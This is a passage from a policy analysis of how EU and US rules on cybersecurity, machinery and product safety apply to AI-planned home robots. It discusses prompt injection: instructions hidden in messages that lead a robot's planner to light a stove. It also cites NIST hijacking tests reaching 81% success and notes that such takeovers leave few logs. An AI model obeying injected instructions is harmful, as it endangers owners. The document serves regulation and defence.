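An AI company may withdraw a model well before a robot's support period ends. A robot maker that depends on such a model needs either a long contract or a replacement planner that it has tested with the rest of the robot.

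Products on the market before December 11, 2027 are exempt from everything except the reporting duties, unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The date applies to each unit rather than to the design, so a G1 humanoid first supplied in the EU in 2028 will have to comply even though one supplied in 2026 will not. The Act therefore gives current G1 owners no right to a repair of the radio flaw that Unitree said it could fix only in new hardware.

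A software update can be a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose or increases its security risk in a way the maker had not foreseen. If a maker sells a kitchen robot in 2026 and sends it an update in 2028 that lets it read email, the update could bring the robot under the full Act. It is less clear whether replacing the planner's AI model would count, since the new model may do the same job but respond differently to hidden instructions. The maker would need test results to show that the risk had not increased. An update that only improves security normally doesn't count, so the rule gives makers no reason to withhold security fixes.

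### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

*Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) points out that vulnerability disclosure used to depend mainly on voluntary cooperation. Under the Act, a maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability now has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The maker must also inform affected users.

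The reports go to a national cyber-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through an online platform described in ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. The platform opened on September 11 as planned, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). A report on an unrepaired flaw could help attackers if it leaked, so in exceptional circumstances the national team may delay sharing it with other countries, as the European Commission explains.

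NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that the reporting rules began more than a year before the technical rules take effect. The reporting rules may be the only part of the Act that ever applies to robots people already own.

The duty to report vulnerabilities has a large gap, however, because it applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. When researchers take over their own robots, as they did with Unitree's, the duty does not apply, though they can notify the authorities voluntarily.

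Prompt-level takeovers may also go unnoticed, because the home system records only a valid command from the owner's account. Without a record of what the planner read, the maker may never find the evidence that would require it to report the takeover.

### Does prompt injection count as a vulnerability?

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A planner's tendency to follow instructions hidden in an email seems to fit this definition. From December 2027, the Act prohibits makers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. If prompt injection cannot be fully prevented, the Act, read literally, could ban the sale of every robot whose language model reads outside text.

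Authorities probably won't apply the rule that way, because it depends on the maker's risk assessment and a weakness is exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively in practical conditions. A maker could argue that hidden instructions may mislead its agent's planner but cannot cause harm, because a separate action gate blocks dangerous commands. If authorities accept this argument, makers will have a strong legal reason to install such gates and collect evidence that they work.

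Where a requirement is incompatible with a product, the Act's introductory text allows the maker to deal with the risk in other ways, such as informing users or limiting the product to trusted environments. Neither should be enough for a robot that can light a stove, because a warning in the manual does not help the owner recognise a hostile message, and a home that receives email from strangers is not a trusted environment.

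### Machinery rules and industrial robots

Robots that count as machinery must also meet *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027. It requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or deliberate corruption. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and the machine must keep evidence of changes to its safety-critical software.

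For autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, the control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, which is close to a legal requirement for an action gate. It is unclear whether the rule covers a planner trained before sale whose weights stay fixed afterwards. A robot maker would be unwise to rely on that uncertainty, because the general duty to withstand malicious attempts applies either way.

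The regulation excludes motor vehicles, machines specially designed for police or military use, and household appliances covered by certain other electrical rules. A robot vacuum will usually count as a household appliance, but a humanoid that vacuums, cooks and carries furniture is harder to classify. Its maker may face quite different safety rules depending on the classification.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed requirements for high-risk systems under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The start date for listed uses, such as biometric identification, moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The Omnibus does not amend the Cyber Resilience Act, so that law's dates still stand.

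The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation, expects that manufacturers will then not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

Many of these requirements will depend on whether the AI is a "safety component". An AI model that checks a robot's actions to prevent injuries clearly performs a safety function. A planner intended only for convenience doesn't, but it might still qualify because its malfunction could endanger people. If authorities decide that planners don't qualify, makers could face stricter rules for the checking model than for the planner it restrains. That would discourage them from adding such models, so the Commission should make clear that a planner controlling dangerous actuators is covered.

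Makers cannot wait for official standards before they assess these risks. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to use current technical standards in the meantime and, to avoid liability, to consider the state of science and technology. A maker that ignored published research on hostile signs would have a weak defence after an accident.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, a voluntary standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. It covers the robot and the whole installation, including the work of the integrator, the company that combines the robot with tools, sensors and software. The standard does not cover home robots, but its coverage of the whole installation is a useful model for AI agents, whose tools also need to be assessed together.

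### What NIST has published

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads work on agent security at NIST. In January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it published the results of hijacking tests on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new attack that testers developed for that model succeeded in 81%. Repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

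The model is now old, so these figures are weak evidence about today's agents. The difference between 11% and 81% still matters to anyone writing a standard, because a test that uses only known attacks can make a product look far safer than it is.

In January 2026, NIST (2026) asked companies and researchers how to measure and improve the security of agents that act on real-world systems. It warned that hijacking and backdoors could affect public safety. CAISI then launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative with other federal partners. According to ExecutiveGov, industry-led standards are one of the initiative's three priorities. The law firm Pillsbury lists further consultations in early 2026, including one on a concept paper about agent identity, which is relevant to how a machine can identify whose agent is sending it commands.

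NIST cannot force companies to follow its standards. Pillsbury expects them to influence government purchasing and the work of supervisors, so some companies may have little choice but to follow them. A firm that sells cheap robots to households would face much less pressure.

### Who could recall a hijackable robot?

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission could order a recall of a home robot. A company must notify the agency within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard. Most recalls are voluntary agreements, but after a hearing the agency can order a company to repair or replace the product or refund its price.

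When the CPSC judges whether a hazard is substantial, it can consider how many defective products exist and how severe the possible injuries are, criteria that fit a flaw shared by a whole fleet. But the agency would still have to show that a robot is defective even if nobody has hijacked it yet, and the Jeep recall did not settle that question. Because the agency's powers concern injuries, they would also be of little use against a robot that only spies on its owner. In factories, the workplace-safety agency OSHA can act against employers but cannot order a manufacturer to recall its robots.

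If a product breaks the Cyber Resilience Act and presents a significant cybersecurity risk, European authorities will have to require the company to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. They will also be able to demand action over a product that complies with the Act if it presents a significant cybersecurity risk and endangers people's health or safety. In urgent cases where national authorities have not acted effectively, the Commission will be able to order a recall across the EU.

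| | Cars under UN Regulation 155 | Home robots under the Act, from December 2027 | Home robots in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | An authority approves the company's procedures and each vehicle type | The maker usually assesses its own product | No general federal security approval |
| Monitoring after sale | The maker watches for attacks and reports at least once a year | The maker handles flaws during the support period and reports exploited ones within 24 hours | The company reports defects that could create a substantial hazard |
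| Power to compel repair | The authority can withdraw the company's certificate, which can cost it vehicle approvals | Authorities can order repairs or recalls and impose fines | The CPSC can order a repair, replacement or refund after a hearing |

The rules for robots lag furthest behind those for cars in approval before sale. Authorities can partly make up for this with "sweeps", in which several countries check the same kind of product at once. They may buy the products under a cover identity. But sweeps happen after people have begun using the machines, and they depend on authorities having enough skilled staff.

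The European rules on repair may prove stronger for robots than for cars. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An authority can also order one specific repair, which is easier to justify than withdrawing a carmaker's certificate over a single flaw.

### When three companies build one agent

Suppose one company sells a kitchen robot, a second supplies the language model that plans its movements, and a third supplies a tool for reading messages. A hidden instruction in a message then makes the robot light the stove.

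Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the company that markets the robot under its own name is responsible for the whole product, including built-in components. It must investigate those components with appropriate care, for example by checking their update history and known vulnerabilities or by testing them. If it finds a flaw in one, it must tell the supplier and deal with the problem in its own product. If the flaw is in a supplier's model, the company probably can't retrain the model, but it can limit the robot's use of the stove.

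The model supplier's duties may depend on where the model runs. A model sold for installation on the robot looks like an ordinary software component, and its supplier may have duties of its own. A general-purpose model on the supplier's servers may fall outside the Act, which excludes cloud services that the robot maker was not responsible for developing. A separate EU directive covers the security of cloud providers, but it is less suited to judging whether a model follows a stranger's instructions. The robot maker's contract with the supplier should therefore guarantee what the robot maker needs, including notice before the model changes and the results of hijacking tests.

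If the owner adds the message-reading tool, no company has sold the complete combination. The robot maker must consider uses it can reasonably foresee, and it can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee such a tool if it advertises that owners can connect one. It has a stronger defense if an owner bypasses its restrictions. The same problem arises when people connect outside agents to Google Home, since each company can say that its own part worked correctly.

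A business that buys robots, gives them a new AI agent and resells them can become subject to the manufacturer's duties. Importers have duties too, including correcting or recalling products they know to be non-compliant. European authorities therefore have a company they can act against even if the robot's maker is in China and does not respond.

A separate directive on product liability governs compensation and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person will have to prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to provide security updates. Proving the cause may still be difficult if the robot kept no record of the message used to hijack it.

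The company that sells the complete robot should carry most of the responsibility, because it decides which actuators the planner can reach. Makers of models and tools should answer for flaws in their own products and for withholding information the robot company needs.

### Rules now, or measurement first?

Supporters of binding rules can point to flaws that engineers already know how to prevent, such as shared keys, missing logins and unsigned firmware. Buyers can't see these flaws, so makers gain little from spending money to prevent them. Voluntary repair has also worked poorly. Only about half of the robot flaws in the Robotic Hacking Community's database have confirmed fixes. Delay also has a lasting effect, because robots sold before a law applies are often permanently exempt from it.

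The argument for waiting is much stronger for prompt injection. A regulator that set a pass mark using the attacks known in 2024 might have approved the agent that NIST's testers later hijacked in 81% of cases. Makers would have paid for a certificate that misled buyers, and the cost would have been hardest on small companies. The EU's experience also supports some caution, since it postponed its high-risk AI rules partly because the technical standards were late.

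This is a good reason not to prescribe a particular filter or an acceptable hijacking rate for planners yet, but it doesn't justify delaying rules on updates, access control or the force of a robot's arm. Inspectors can already test those, as well as whether an action gate blocks harmful commands. The Cyber Resilience Act is broadly right to require a level of security without dictating the technology.

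Better rules for planners will require evidence about real attacks, including failed ones, and the Act is unlikely to produce much of it. ENISA must report to EU governments on security trends every two years, with the first report due by September 2028. That report may contain very little about prompt injection unless makers and researchers also report hijackings that the law does not require them to disclose.
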